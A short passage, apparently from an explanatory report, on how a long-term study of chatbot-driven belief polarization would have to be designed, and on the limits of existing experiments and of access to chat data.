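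A study of stable polarization would have to begin with people who hold opposing beliefs about the same fact, let them use chatbots as they normally do, and measure their beliefs repeatedly for years. The longest experiment described here lasted eight weeks after its trial period, and it concerned support for a policy. Chat records could cover much longer periods, but the companies that run the chatbots own much of that data, according to *Long-term Measurements* (2026).
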